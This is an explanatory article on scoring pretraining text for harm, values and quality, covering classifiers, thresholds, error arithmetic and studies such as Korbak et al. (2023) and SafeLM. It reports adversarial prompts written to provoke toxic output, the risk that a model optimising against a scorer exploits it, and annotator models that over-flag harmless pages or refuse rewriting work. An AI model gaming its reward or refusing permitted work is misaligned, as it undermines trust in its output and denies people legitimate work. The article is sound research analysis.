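# Scoring Pretraining Corpora for Harm, Values and Quality

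## What it means to score a training corpus

A large language model learns to write from a corpus, a collection of text that may contain trillions of words. Scoring the corpus means giving each document a label or number, before training begins, for how harmful it is, what values it expresses or how useful it is as training material. Developers then use the scores to decide which text to train on, and in what form.

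Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in passages of raw text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real next token more probable. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages begun in 2007. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and has not been trained as an assistant. Many developers reserve better text for the end of pretraining, a stage they call midtraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used 50 billion of their 550 billion tokens for this stage. Post-training then turns the base model into a chatbot, using example conversations and feedback on its answers. Tice and colleagues found that differences in pretraining text still affected their models' behaviour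 after identical post-training, which is one reason to care what the corpus contains.

### From a rubric to a threshold

Pretraining corpora are too large for people to read, so scoring one requires a document scorer, meaning any program or model that assigns a label or number to a document or part of one. The usual way to build a scorer follows *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which introduced FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token web corpus, and FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus of educational pages selected from it. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure as the dominant one since 2024.

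Scoring a corpus begins with a rubric, the written criteria for each score. The FineWeb-Edu rubric is additive. A page earns a first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, a third if it suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula, and a fifth if it is outstanding for teaching. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, a 2026 paper, reuses this wording and adds only a note about language. The propella-1 rubric is far longer, covering 18 properties in about 8,000 words, with worked examples for borderline cases.

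Next, people or an annotator model (a general language model given the rubric) score a sample of documents. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They used 410,000 of those scores to train a distilled classifier, a much smaller model that imitates the annotator's scores using a fraction of the compute, and kept the other 50,000 to test it. The classifier then scored the full corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

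To use a score, developers pick a threshold, the value at which a document counts as having the attribute. A document that reaches the threshold is a flagged document. Developers act against documents flagged for harm and keep those flagged for quality. The choice of threshold can matter more than any detail of the classifier. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 3 on the educational scale retains 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and a threshold of 2 retains 5.4 trillion. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge and reasoning tests and performance on other benchmarks. Their choice reflected what they wanted from the trained model, so a developer with other aims could reasonably choose a different threshold.

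### Acting on the score

Developers do four things with scored text.

- Remove it. The makers of the Beam model filtered sexual content out of their corpus, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).
- Tag it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, left some unsafe passages in place and scattered a special warning token through them.
- Weight it, so that the model sees some documents more often than others. The team behind *Gaperon* (2025), a set of French and English models, used a quality score this way as well as for filtering.
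- Rewrite it. Maini and colleagues had a language model turn a web page about lynching postcards into a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child.

Some projects combine these, choosing by severity. For a corpus of old books and newspapers, *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding a content warning to mildly toxic texts and rewriting the most toxic ones.

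If a scorer wrongly flags a harmless page, the effect depends on what the developer does with flagged pages. Removal loses the page, tagging trains the model to connect a warning with harmless text, and rewriting replaces a person's words with model-generated text. If the scorer misses a harmful page, that page goes into training unchanged whichever action the developer chose.

### Kinds of scorer, from cheap to expensive

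The scorer that needs the least compute is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases whose presence flags a document. C4, an early web corpus still in use, leaves out every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. Blocklists ignore context. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch", a word on such lists, and every one referred to a dog or another animal. Blocklists are still used for topics with a distinctive vocabulary. Tice and colleagues used one to find text about AI systems, and it flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data.

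A bag-of-words classifier learns which words and short runs of words go with a label, and largely ignores how the rest of the text fits together. The most common one is fastText. *DataComp-LM* (2024) trained it on single words and adjacent pairs, using chosen reference text as the good examples and ordinary web pages as the bad ones. This method needs no rubric because the choice of examples defines quality. It is also fast. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens takes 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs.

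An embedding model converts a passage into a list of numbers that partly captures its meaning, and a small added layer converts those numbers into a score. Developers may train only the added layer, as Penedo and colleagues did, or fine-tune the whole model. Their classifier took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors to score the same 15 trillion tokens. Its embedding model has 110 million parameters and can process only 512 tokens at once, or a few hundred words, so it cannot process a long document whole.

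Reward models come next, although their sizes vary a good deal. A reward model outputs a number for how preferable a text is, and it usually learns from pairs. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) sets out the standard method, in which each training example holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. If r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, then

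probability that A beats B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

and training raises this probability for the response that the judge preferred. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Add ten points to every response to one prompt and the fit is exactly as good as before, so nothing in the training forces scores for different prompts onto a common scale. That is awkward for anyone who wants to rank a whole corpus. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that common benchmarks for reward models compare responses only within a prompt, while data selection depends on comparisons between prompts too. One way round the problem is to compare corpus documents with each other directly. Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, asked a language model which of two web excerpts better met a criterion, then distilled the answers into models of roughly 1 and 4 billion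 parameters that score one text at a time.

The most expensive option is to run the annotator model itself on every document. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) estimated that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu this way would cost about $46 million at the prices of Google's Gemini Flash. It used cheaper scorers instead, running fastText first and then a classifier 50 times as expensive on the documents that remained. Some developers borrow a guardrail model, a classifier built to judge a chatbot's inputs and outputs. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a small guardrail model to label its pretraining text, inserting a "Safe" or "Unsafe" verdict after each short segment.

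### Harm, values and quality

Any of these scorers can measure any attribute, and the attributes are easy to confuse. A harm score measures whether a text promotes or enables damage, for example through hatred or instructions for fraud. A quality score measures how good a text is as training material, often using educational usefulness as a proxy. Harmful text is not always low in quality. A clear, accurate guide to making a poison would score high on both measures, and a garbled page of shoe advertisements would score low on both. For its Hindi model, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) therefore used an annotator model to score 320,000 documents separately for educational usefulness and toxicity.

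Harm is also hard to score because a text can depict it, discuss it or endorse it, and all three often use the same words. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, gave discussion its own category, "Topical", between "Safe" and "Toxic".

A value score records what a text treats as good or important. The categories usually come from psychology, either from Shalom Schwartz's basic human values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, or from moral foundations theory, which includes care, fairness and loyalty. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) describes how researchers have moved from detecting such values in sentences to using the detectors as measuring instruments, in one case on more than six million Reddit posts. Neither end of a value scale is obviously bad, so a developer who filters on one has to decide which values should appear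 more often in the training data. Measuring the scorer's accuracy cannot settle that choice.

### Counting the errors

Work on scorers often uses five measures. The base rate is the share of documents in the corpus that have the attribute. Precision is the share of flagged documents that have the attribute, and recall is the share of documents with the attribute that the scorer flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either one is low. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

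Suppose that 1% of a corpus is harmful, and that a scorer catches 90% of the harmful documents while wrongly flagging 3% of the harmless ones. In a million documents:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 29,700 | 960,300 | 990,000 |
| Total | 38,700 | 961,300 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0297), or about 23%, so more than three in four flagged documents are harmless. F1 is 0.37. Simple accuracy, the share of documents with the right label, is 96.9%, but a scorer that never flagged anything would reach 99%. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who flagged documents at random, one at a rate of 1% and the other at 3.87%, would agree 95.2% of the time. The scorer's 96.9% is about a third of the way from that level to perfect agreement, which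 gives a kappa of 0.36.

Precision is low because there are 99 harmless documents for every harmful one. Wrongly flagging just 3% of the harmless documents produces about three false alarms for every harmful document in the corpus, so even 100% recall would raise precision to only 25%. To reach 90% precision without changing recall, the scorer would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.1%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also lets more harmful text through.

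Real base rates are close to this. Mendu and colleagues labelled three million web pages with OpenAI's GPT-4o and classed between 2.1% and 4.1% of them as toxic, depending on the corpus. Most individual kinds of harm fell below 1%. Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful pages, because a random sample would contain too few to learn from. The scorer in the example would have a precision of 97% on a test set that was half harmful. The same caution applies to the 0.88 that Mendu and colleagues report for their own classifier, because they removed some of the safe pages before building its test set.

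A second scorer run only on flagged documents starts from a base rate of 23% instead of 1%. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, precision would rise to about 90% and recall would fall to 81%. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because both scorers might wrongly flag the same documents, such as news reports of violence.

How much low precision matters depends on the action. Removal in the example deletes 90% of the harmful documents and 3% of the harmless ones, which many developers would accept if the losses fell evenly across the corpus. Rewriting would use most of its compute on harmless text. Developers deliberately favor either recall or precision. To miss as little harmful text as possible, Maini and colleagues scored each text for harm from 0 to 5 with two scorers and kept the higher score. Li, Zeller and colleagues wanted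 a corpus with nothing above primary-school level, so they favored precision. On a test collection, their filter let through none of the harder passages and only about 35% of the suitable ones.

### Agreement with a stronger model

All of these measures compare a scorer with reference labels, which often come from another model. Penedo and colleagues report an F1 of 82% for their educational classifier, treating Llama 3's labels as correct. Idahl and colleagues checked their models against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Such figures measure how closely a small model reproduces a large one's labels, which is useful because that is a distilled classifier's only task, but they don't measure whether the large model applied the rubric correctly.

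In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had human raters score 100 documents with the FineWeb-Edu rubric, three raters per document. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama annotator's. The raters were master's students, and the documents were those whose classifier scores changed most after rewording, so the gap on ordinary pages may well be smaller. It is still a large gap, because lowering the FineWeb-Edu cutoff by one point expands the dataset from 1.3 trillion tokens to 5.4 trillion.

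Human labels are also imperfect. The two experts who labelled the test pages for Mendu and colleagues each had over five years' experience, yet they disagreed on some pages and had to refine their guidelines as they went. But researchers can see where people disagree and investigate. When a classifier copies its annotator's mistake, the comparison counts the mistake as correct, and a scorer that labelled the same document correctly would be penalized.

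## A toxicity classifier used as a reward model, 2023

In 2023, developers who wanted a less toxic language model usually pretrained it on ordinary web text and corrected its behaviour afterwards. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used scores during pretraining instead. They called this pretraining with human feedback, although they used automatic scorers in place of human raters. They treated the scores as a reward.

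### The three scorers

In the main experiment, which concerned toxicity, Korbak and colleagues scored text with the "unbiased" version of Detoxify, a free library of comment classifiers from the company Unitary. This version adapts RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model from Facebook, and has 124 million parameters. Unitary trained it on public comments from a 2019 contest that Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, held to improve toxicity detection. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, up to ten people rated each comment. Their instructions defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that might make someone leave a discussion.

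Detoxify scored 0.936 on the contest's measure, just behind the winning entry's 0.947. The measure combines several versions of AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A high AUC means Detoxify puts comments in roughly the right order, but it doesn't measure precision, which also depends on the threshold and the base rate.

In *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, Unitary acknowledged Detoxify's weaknesses. The sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" has a toxicity score of 99.70%, which falls to 0.05% without the word "stupid". Detoxify does more than match words against a blocklist, since "Women are not as smart as men" scores 91.41% and contains no rude words. But Unitary warned that the models would probably behave unexpectedly on text unlike the comments they were trained on, and most of a pretraining corpus is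 unlike those comments.

Korbak and colleagues dealt with one part of this mismatch, the difference in length. Detoxify was trained on short comments, so they split every training document into sentences and scored each one separately. A sentence's reward was the negative of its predicted probability of being toxic, so a sentence with a probability of 0.9 had a reward of −0.9.

Of the other two scorers, one was Scrubadub, which detects personal data. It uses fixed patterns to find items such as email addresses and phone numbers, and a small language model to find the names of people, places and organisations. The reward was minus the number of detections per character, so the names in an encyclopedia article about a head of state would lower its score. The other scorer, pycodestyle, checks Python code against the language's official style guide. Korbak and colleagues scored code line by line,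 although whether a line breaks a rule can depend on the lines above it.

### How a score enters training

Call the sentences of a document s₁ to sₙ, and the reward for each one R(s). Filtering changes only which documents the model sees:

keep the document if [R(s₁) + … + R(sₙ)] / n > t

Here t is the threshold. The model trains normally on the remaining documents, repeating them until it has used its full token budget.

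Conditional training keeps every document. It places a control token before each sentence, a "good" token if R(s) is at least t and a "bad" token if it is lower, and then trains the model on the tagged text:

maximise log π(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ)

where π is the probability that the model assigns and each c is a control token. The model still learns what toxic sentences look like, but it also learns that they follow the bad token. To generate text, the researchers started the model with the good token and, for toxicity, stopped it from producing either token itself. They left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

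The third method, reward-weighted regression, changes how much the model learns from each sentence:

maximise the sum over i of exp(R(sᵢ)/β) × log π(sᵢ | earlier sentences)

The constant β sets how steeply the weight falls as toxicity rises. For toxicity the researchers chose β = 1, which makes the decline gentle. A sentence with a toxicity of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.99, and one at 0.9 gets 0.41. Even a sentence that Detoxify scored 1, the maximum, would get a weight of 0.37, so the model would still learn from it. With β = 0.1, the weight would be about 0.0001 at a toxicity of 0.9 and 0.90 at 0.01.

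Korbak and colleagues tested two further methods. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of tokens in low-scoring sentences. Advantage-weighted regression is a variant of the weighting method that subtracts the reward the model predicts at each point.

### The fall in measured toxicity

The models were small even for 2023. Each had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, so the toxicity scorer was as large as the model trained on its scores. Each model trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The toxicity and personal-data experiments took these from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public text collection, and the code experiment took them from 1.5 million Python files.

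The researchers generated 4,096 short passages from each model and averaged their Detoxify scores. The average was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the model with good and bad tags, about a thirteenfold drop. A low average could hide a few very toxic passages, but measures of the worst outputs also fell about tenfold. Filtering also worked well. Reward-weighted regression barely reduced toxicity, as expected given its gentle weights.

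Tagging had little effect on performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests given to each model after further training. The tagged model averaged 71.4 and the ordinary one 72.1, a gap no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The filtered model scored 71.0 and the reward-weighted one 58.2. Tagging did less well on code. It produced more style violations than filtering did, and the tagged model solved fewer programming problems than the ordinary one.

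The team also attacked its models with prompts that OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote to draw out offensive replies. Over ten rounds, InstructGPT used the most successful prompts as examples for writing more. The worst prompts it found produced an average toxicity of 0.96 in the ordinary model and 0.16 in the tagged model. Tagging made the model harder to provoke but did not make it safe, since the attacks were still becoming more effective when the experiment ended.

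The timing of the feedback also mattered. A model pretrained normally for half its tokens and given feedback only for the rest never caught up with one trained with tags throughout. On personal data, the first ended at 0.0018 and the second at 0.0013. Korbak and colleagues also point to later work on Google's PaLM 2, in which adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data gave good results on toxicity.

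### One bad sentence in a hundred

Filtering and tagging used the same sentence scores, but the filter averaged them over a document. Averaging can hide a short toxic passage. Take a document of 100 sentences in which one has a toxicity of 0.9 and the other 99 have 0.01:

mean toxicity = (0.9 + 99 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.0189

Suppose the toxicity threshold is 0.05 for both documents and sentences, and a document scores below it overall but contains one toxic sentence. A document filter keeps the whole document, so the model learns the toxic sentence as ordinary text. A sentence tagger puts a bad token before the toxic sentence and a good token before each of the others.

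The thresholds in the experiment were far stricter, at 0.00078 for a document's average and 0.00056 for a sentence. At those values the filter would have dropped this document. One sentence at 0.9 would have excluded any document of up to 1,153 sentences, even if every other sentence scored zero. The filter therefore let little toxic text through, but it also discarded most of the data. Under the forum post *pretraining language models with human preferences*, one of the researchers explained that the filter kept only the best-scoring 25% of the data, and that the model went through it about four times.

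The sentence tags were equally strict. All 99 harmless sentences in the example would have received a bad token, because their score of 0.01 is well above the 0.00056 threshold. Unitary's sentence about the essay, with "stupid" removed, would have barely qualified as good. The bad token therefore covered everything except very clean text, and the good token taught the model to write like the cleanest part of the Pile.

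This complicates the paper's comparison between filtering and tagging. The filtered model saw less varied text, saw it repeatedly and used a different threshold, so its results can't be attributed to removal alone. A filter that removed single sentences would have matched the tags more closely, though it would have left gaps in the documents.

A developer who has to accept or reject whole documents could use the highest sentence score instead of the average. This catches a single harmful sentence, but longer documents are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, independently of one another, a harmless document of 100 sentences has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one wrong flag. The team released the scored corpus on Hugging Face with each document's list of scores as well as the average, so other researchers can try either rule.

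Using two tags also commits the developer to a single distinction before training starts. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with 844 labels, again attached to segments within a document. The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. A label applies if any of its features is active anywhere in a segment, as in the highest-score rule. Labels therefore apply to segments much more often than their features are active at any one token, and the researchers had to discard general labels that would have appeared almost everywhere. The method uses no toxicity classifier, and developers can choose after training which labels to steer towards or away from. The labels reach the model through a separate channel that the text cannot alter,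 and the resulting 3-billion-parameter model resisted adversarial prompts that defeated the usual ways of steering comparable models.

### The same classifier scored the results

Detoxify labelled the training data in the 2023 experiment and also judged the trained models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a 2025 paper on search systems, calls this problem circularity and warns that when an evaluator's output shapes a system, a good result from that evaluator may only confirm its own preferences. Korbak and colleagues tested toxicity in several ways, including the worst outputs, the InstructGPT attacks and RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of difficult prompts, but Detoxify supplied every score. The tests of general ability did not depend on Detoxify, but they don't measure toxicity. The 2023 paper reports no human ratings of toxicity and no scores from a second toxicity classifier.

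A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an ordinary model writes 10,000 passages. The classifier flags 200 of them, half correctly, and misses another 50 that are toxic. Training on the classifier's labels then cuts the flagged passages to 20, half of them toxic, but does not reduce the kind of toxicity that the classifier misses. Measured toxicity has fallen tenfold, but actual toxicity has fallen only by a factor of 2.5, from 150 passages to 60.

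Classifier errors can also understate the fall in toxicity. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate text from models that had already been strongly detoxified. Most of the passages that Perspective, Jigsaw's own toxicity classifier, still scored above 0.75 were false alarms, and mentions of identity groups were especially common among them. If Detoxify behaved in the same way, part of the remaining 0.0011 came from harmless text. The tagged model was very likely less toxic, because Detoxify is good at recognising insults and profanity, which are a large part of what people mean by toxicity, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

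The other two tasks are less exposed to this problem. The Python checker nearly defines what it measures, since compliance with the style guide mostly depends on fixed rules, so using it twice does little harm. The personal-data detector falls in between. Its patterns for card numbers are fairly reliable, but a model could lower its score just by naming fewer public figures.

Scoring a model's outputs with additional classifiers is an easy way to check a result. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to make an existing language model less toxic, scored its final outputs with four classifiers, including the one used as the reward model. Its main result held under all four, but the size of the effect varied. One method reduced toxicity about fourfold relative to standard training according to the paper's usual evaluation classifier, and about tenfold according to two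 English classifiers. Both English classifiers were trained on Jigsaw comments, so they probably share some blind spots. Human raters are still the stronger check, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends using them.

The 2023 design was fairly safe in one respect, because Detoxify scored only text that already existed. The model could not try out wordings during training and discover which ones the classifier misjudged, as it can in reinforcement learning. *RePro* (2025) trained a model to rephrase web pages and tested two data-selection scorers as its reward, including the fastText classifier from *DataComp-LM*. It concluded that a scorer useful for choosing documents can still make a poor reward, because a reward must also be possible to optimise and hard to exploit.

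### Reward models trained on chat

Detoxify is a reward model only in a loose sense, since the term now usually refers to a model trained on people's choices between two chatbot answers. There appears to be no clear published case of a developer scoring a whole pretraining corpus with a model of that kind, though it would seem a natural next step because such models can be 60 times larger than Detoxify and judge more than rudeness. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes other kinds of scorer: classifiers like the one from *DataComp-LM*, and methods that favour documents on which the prediction errors of a set of models best indicate how able those models are.

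The nearest case, from Meta, is *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), which used a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to judge possible 128-token continuations of pretraining documents. At first the model tended to rate continuations that felt complete above ones that fitted the preceding text. This makes sense for chatbot answers, but a 128-token piece of a web page nearly always stops in the middle of something. The researchers told the judge to ignore incompleteness and trained it further on pairs of passages, each an original and a version that a larger Llama model had deliberately made worse. They also had to retrain the chat model to rewrite unsafe passages, because it refused at first.

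These tendencies would probably affect the scoring of whole documents too. A character's threat is ordinary in a novel but would be alarming as a chatbot's reply. A railway timetable doesn't answer any question in the reward model's input, and it lacks the explanations and courtesies that people reward in a chat.

The missing prompt also makes it harder to compare scores across a corpus. Training on pairs doesn't enforce a common scale, but reward models partly learn one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to select the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. The average human helpfulness rating of the selected answers ranged from 3.20 to 3.33 across the models, on a scale from 0 to 4. Random selection would have averaged 2.83, and perfect selection 3.73.

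But this ability seems to depend on having the real prompt. With the real prompts, the correlation between the models' average scores for each prompt's answers and the average human ratings was between 0.40 and 0.58. It fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when the researchers replaced every prompt with one generic instruction. One of the instructions they tried was "Write something.", which is close to what a developer would have to use for a web page. The test may exaggerate the problem, since a chatbot's answer can make little sense without its question, while most web pages are written to stand alone.

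For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of answers in one part of a dataset kept between 46% and 60% in a related dataset. The sources in a web corpus differ from each other far more than those two datasets do, so a single cutoff could remove most of one source and almost nothing from another.

One remedy is to train reward models on ratings as well as comparisons. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models that differed only in whether they were also trained to predict the average human rating for each prompt. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained to predict ratings chose answers that people had rated 0.118 points higher, though it was slightly worse at ranking answers to the same prompt.

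Another approach is to write a rubric for documents from the start. *CuraWeb* (2026) asked an annotator model to rate web text from 0 to 3 on nine properties, including practical helpfulness and safety. Chat reward models are meant to capture these qualities too, but each *CuraWeb* score has a written definition that applies to a page of text without any prompt.

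## A six-level harm score and its later audit

A rubric written for documents needs no prompt, but an annotator model still has to apply it correctly. Maini and colleagues wrote such a rubric for harm and used it to build SafeLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 and released a version of their classifier. In 2026, another group ran that classifier on a different corpus and compared a sample of its flags with the judgments of a much stronger model. The stronger model disagreed with most of the flags in the sample.

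### Six levels and several kinds of concern

The annotator model returns a whole number and a brief reason, such as "hate speech" or "financial advice". The levels are as follows.

| Score | Name | Text that earns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Nothing unsuitable for any audience, including children |
| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild swearing, non-explicit references to alcohol, mild romance, casual mentions of stressful topics |
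| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Minor insults; mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer; brief mentions of political or religious beliefs |
| 3 | Moderately unsafe | Stereotypes and group insults without aggression, non-graphic sex, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime |
| 4 | Clearly unsafe | Slurs aimed at people, detailed advice that could cause harm, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to illegal activity, encouragement of violence or self-harm |
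| 5 | Highly unsafe | Hate speech, violent threats, promotion of or instructions for illegal or harmful acts, graphic sexual content involving illegal acts, personal information published without consent |

This rubric gives a text the highest level that any part of it reaches, so one sentence can determine the score of a long page. The FineWeb-Edu rubric, by contrast, is additive.

The criteria measure different things, although the numbers look like a single scale from harmless to dangerous. Mild romance matters mainly to someone choosing text for young children, while a savings tip without a disclaimer raises more of a liability concern. A brief mention of religious belief scores 2 whatever the text says about it, so a neutral encyclopedia entry on the Reformation should score higher than a page of mild swearing. At level 5, a published home address counts as much as a violent threat.

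More detail also raises the score. A brief mention of a crime scores 3 and a detailed reference to illegal activity scores 4, so a thorough court report should score higher than a brief one. Neither criterion depends on whether the writer approves of the crime. Approval matters elsewhere in the rubric, but the line between levels 4 and 5 is unclear, since encouraging dangerous actions scores 4 and promoting harmful ones scores 5.

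The rubric's one worked example is a sentence whose speaker thinks "we should overthrow the government" because it is corrupt. The rubric's answer is 4, for "illegal activity". An annotator could also defend a 2, for a political belief, or a 5, for promoting an illegal act.

These boundaries mattered because a text's score determined what Maini and colleagues did with it. They kept text that scored 0, had a model write safer versions of text that scored 1 to 3, and turned text that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request.

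### Labels and training data

The paper's account of its labels is inconsistent. The abstract describes 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, but the body names GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, as the annotator and also mentions 600,000 scored samples. The pages came from the part of FineWeb that Penedo and colleagues had used to train their educational classifier. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the reference labels for the test pages, so the published accuracy figures measure agreement with that model.

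Maini and colleagues report that asking for a reason improved the scores. But the format they requested puts the score first, so in a response that follows it, the explanation comes too late to affect the score. Any benefit would have to come from reasoning before the formatted answer.

For the embedding classifiers, the team combined 30,000 FineWeb pages, most of them safe, with 9,000 examples from more toxic sources. These were 3,000 examples from the message board 4chan, spread evenly over 24 categories of unsafe content; 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups; and 3,000 toxic comments from Jigsaw, the source of Detoxify's training data. The toxic sources made up 23% of the mix, far above the share of toxic content in web text.

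The extra examples give the classifier more harmful text to learn from, but most are short posts, comments and single statements, while nearly all the safe examples are ordinary web pages. This creates a possible shortcut, because the classifier can reduce its training error by learning that text unlike an ordinary web page is probably harmful.

The team also changed the cost of mistakes. During training, it multiplied the loss on every example with a score above 0 by a constant λ, which it set to 100 for the larger embedding models. Let p₀ to p₅ be the true probabilities that a page belongs at each level. An ideal classifier trained with this weight predicts 0 only if

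p₀ > λ × pₖ for every k from 1 to 5

Suppose a page has a 97% chance of being a 0, a 2% chance of being a 5 and a 1% chance of being something else. Without the weight, the classifier predicts 0. The weight multiplies the 2 by 100, and because 200 is greater than 97, the classifier predicts 5. All five unsafe levels have the same weight, so a page that is almost certainly harmless can get the highest harm score. A real classifier only approximates this calculation, and Maini and colleagues accepted the extra false alarms for the sake of recall.

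### High recall and no reported precision

The final scorer gave each text the higher of two scores. One came from gte-base, a 137-million-parameter embedding model that the team fine-tuned, and the other from Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model that received the full rubric. The table shows how these and several alternatives performed on the test pages. F1 is the average over the six levels. The two recall columns cover pages that GPT-4o-mini scored at least 1 and at least 3, respectively.

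| Scorer | F1 | Recall, 1 or higher | Recall, 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | – | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guardrail model) | – | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| gte-base | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| gte-large (the released classifier) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| gte-base and Qwen, higher score | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

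The final scorer missed 5% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored above 0, but 25% at the more serious threshold of 3. If its two components had made their mistakes independently, together they would have missed only 15% at that threshold, so the harmful pages that one missed tended to be hard for the other too.

The comparison omits precision, and a scorer can raise its recall by giving more pages high scores. A scorer that gave every page a 5 would have perfect recall in both columns. Llama 3.1-8B comes closest to this pattern, with the best recall at the threshold of 3 and the lowest F1. The final scorer also has a lower F1 than gte-base alone, and Maini and colleagues acknowledge that it gives harm scores to too many pages that should score 0.

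Small differences in the last column mean little. Every figure there matches a whole number of pages out of 151, after rounding, so the test set probably contained 151 pages that scored 3 or higher. If so, gte-base found 103 of them and gte-large found 99.

The two existing filters did badly, though the comparison was somewhat unfair. Llama Guard is designed to detect serious harms in conversations, so it should not be expected to flag a page for mild swearing or an unqualified savings tip. Its recall at the threshold of 3 is more informative, but that level also includes brief mentions of crime.

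### Over-scoring by small annotator models

Maini and colleagues chose Qwen 2.5-7B after trying five small language models on 128 random FineWeb pages. At the toxicity rates Mendu and colleagues found in web text, about three to five of those pages would be toxic. The test could show which models flagged harmless pages too often, but with so few toxic pages, it could show little about which ones missed harmful text.

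About a quarter of the Llama models' answers broke the required format, which the researchers fixed by supplying the start of each answer. The models also gave a 4 or 5 to many pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers scored 0.

In one case, Llama 3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, which use a light sensor and a small motor to lower a shade in bright sun. The article opens with a joke about the last days of the Earth, in which a glowing ball in the sky sends radiation at anyone who goes outside. Llama cited "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". It seems to have scored the joke's alarming words as if they were serious.

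Two smaller models made mistakes that are harder to explain from the page's text. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave a 3 to a summary of regional rainfall forecasts, for "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity". Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave a 3 to a list of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, for "illegal activity". Neither page contains anything of the kind. The models may have been copying from the prompt, which includes "financial advice" among its sample reasons and "illegal activity" as the answer to its worked example.

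Maini and colleagues attribute the over-scoring to excessive caution in the models and suggest fine-tuning to correct it. If the models are instead copying from the examples in the prompt, the remedy would need to be different, such as varying those examples or adding some whose correct score is 0.

### Taking the highest score in a long document

Maini and colleagues cut long texts into chunks and gave each text its highest chunk score. They set the chunk length for each embedding model, using 512 tokens for gte-base. Taking the highest chunk score, like taking the highest sentence score, catches short harmful passages but makes long documents more likely to be flagged by mistake.

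If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its mistakes are independent, a harmless document of 20 chunks (roughly 7,500 words at 512 tokens per chunk) has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one wrong flag. At 60 chunks, the chance is about 45%. Mistakes within one document are probably not independent, because if one chapter of a chemistry manual confuses the classifier, the next may well confuse it too. For the same average error rate, this clustering would lower the share of long documents with any wrong flag.

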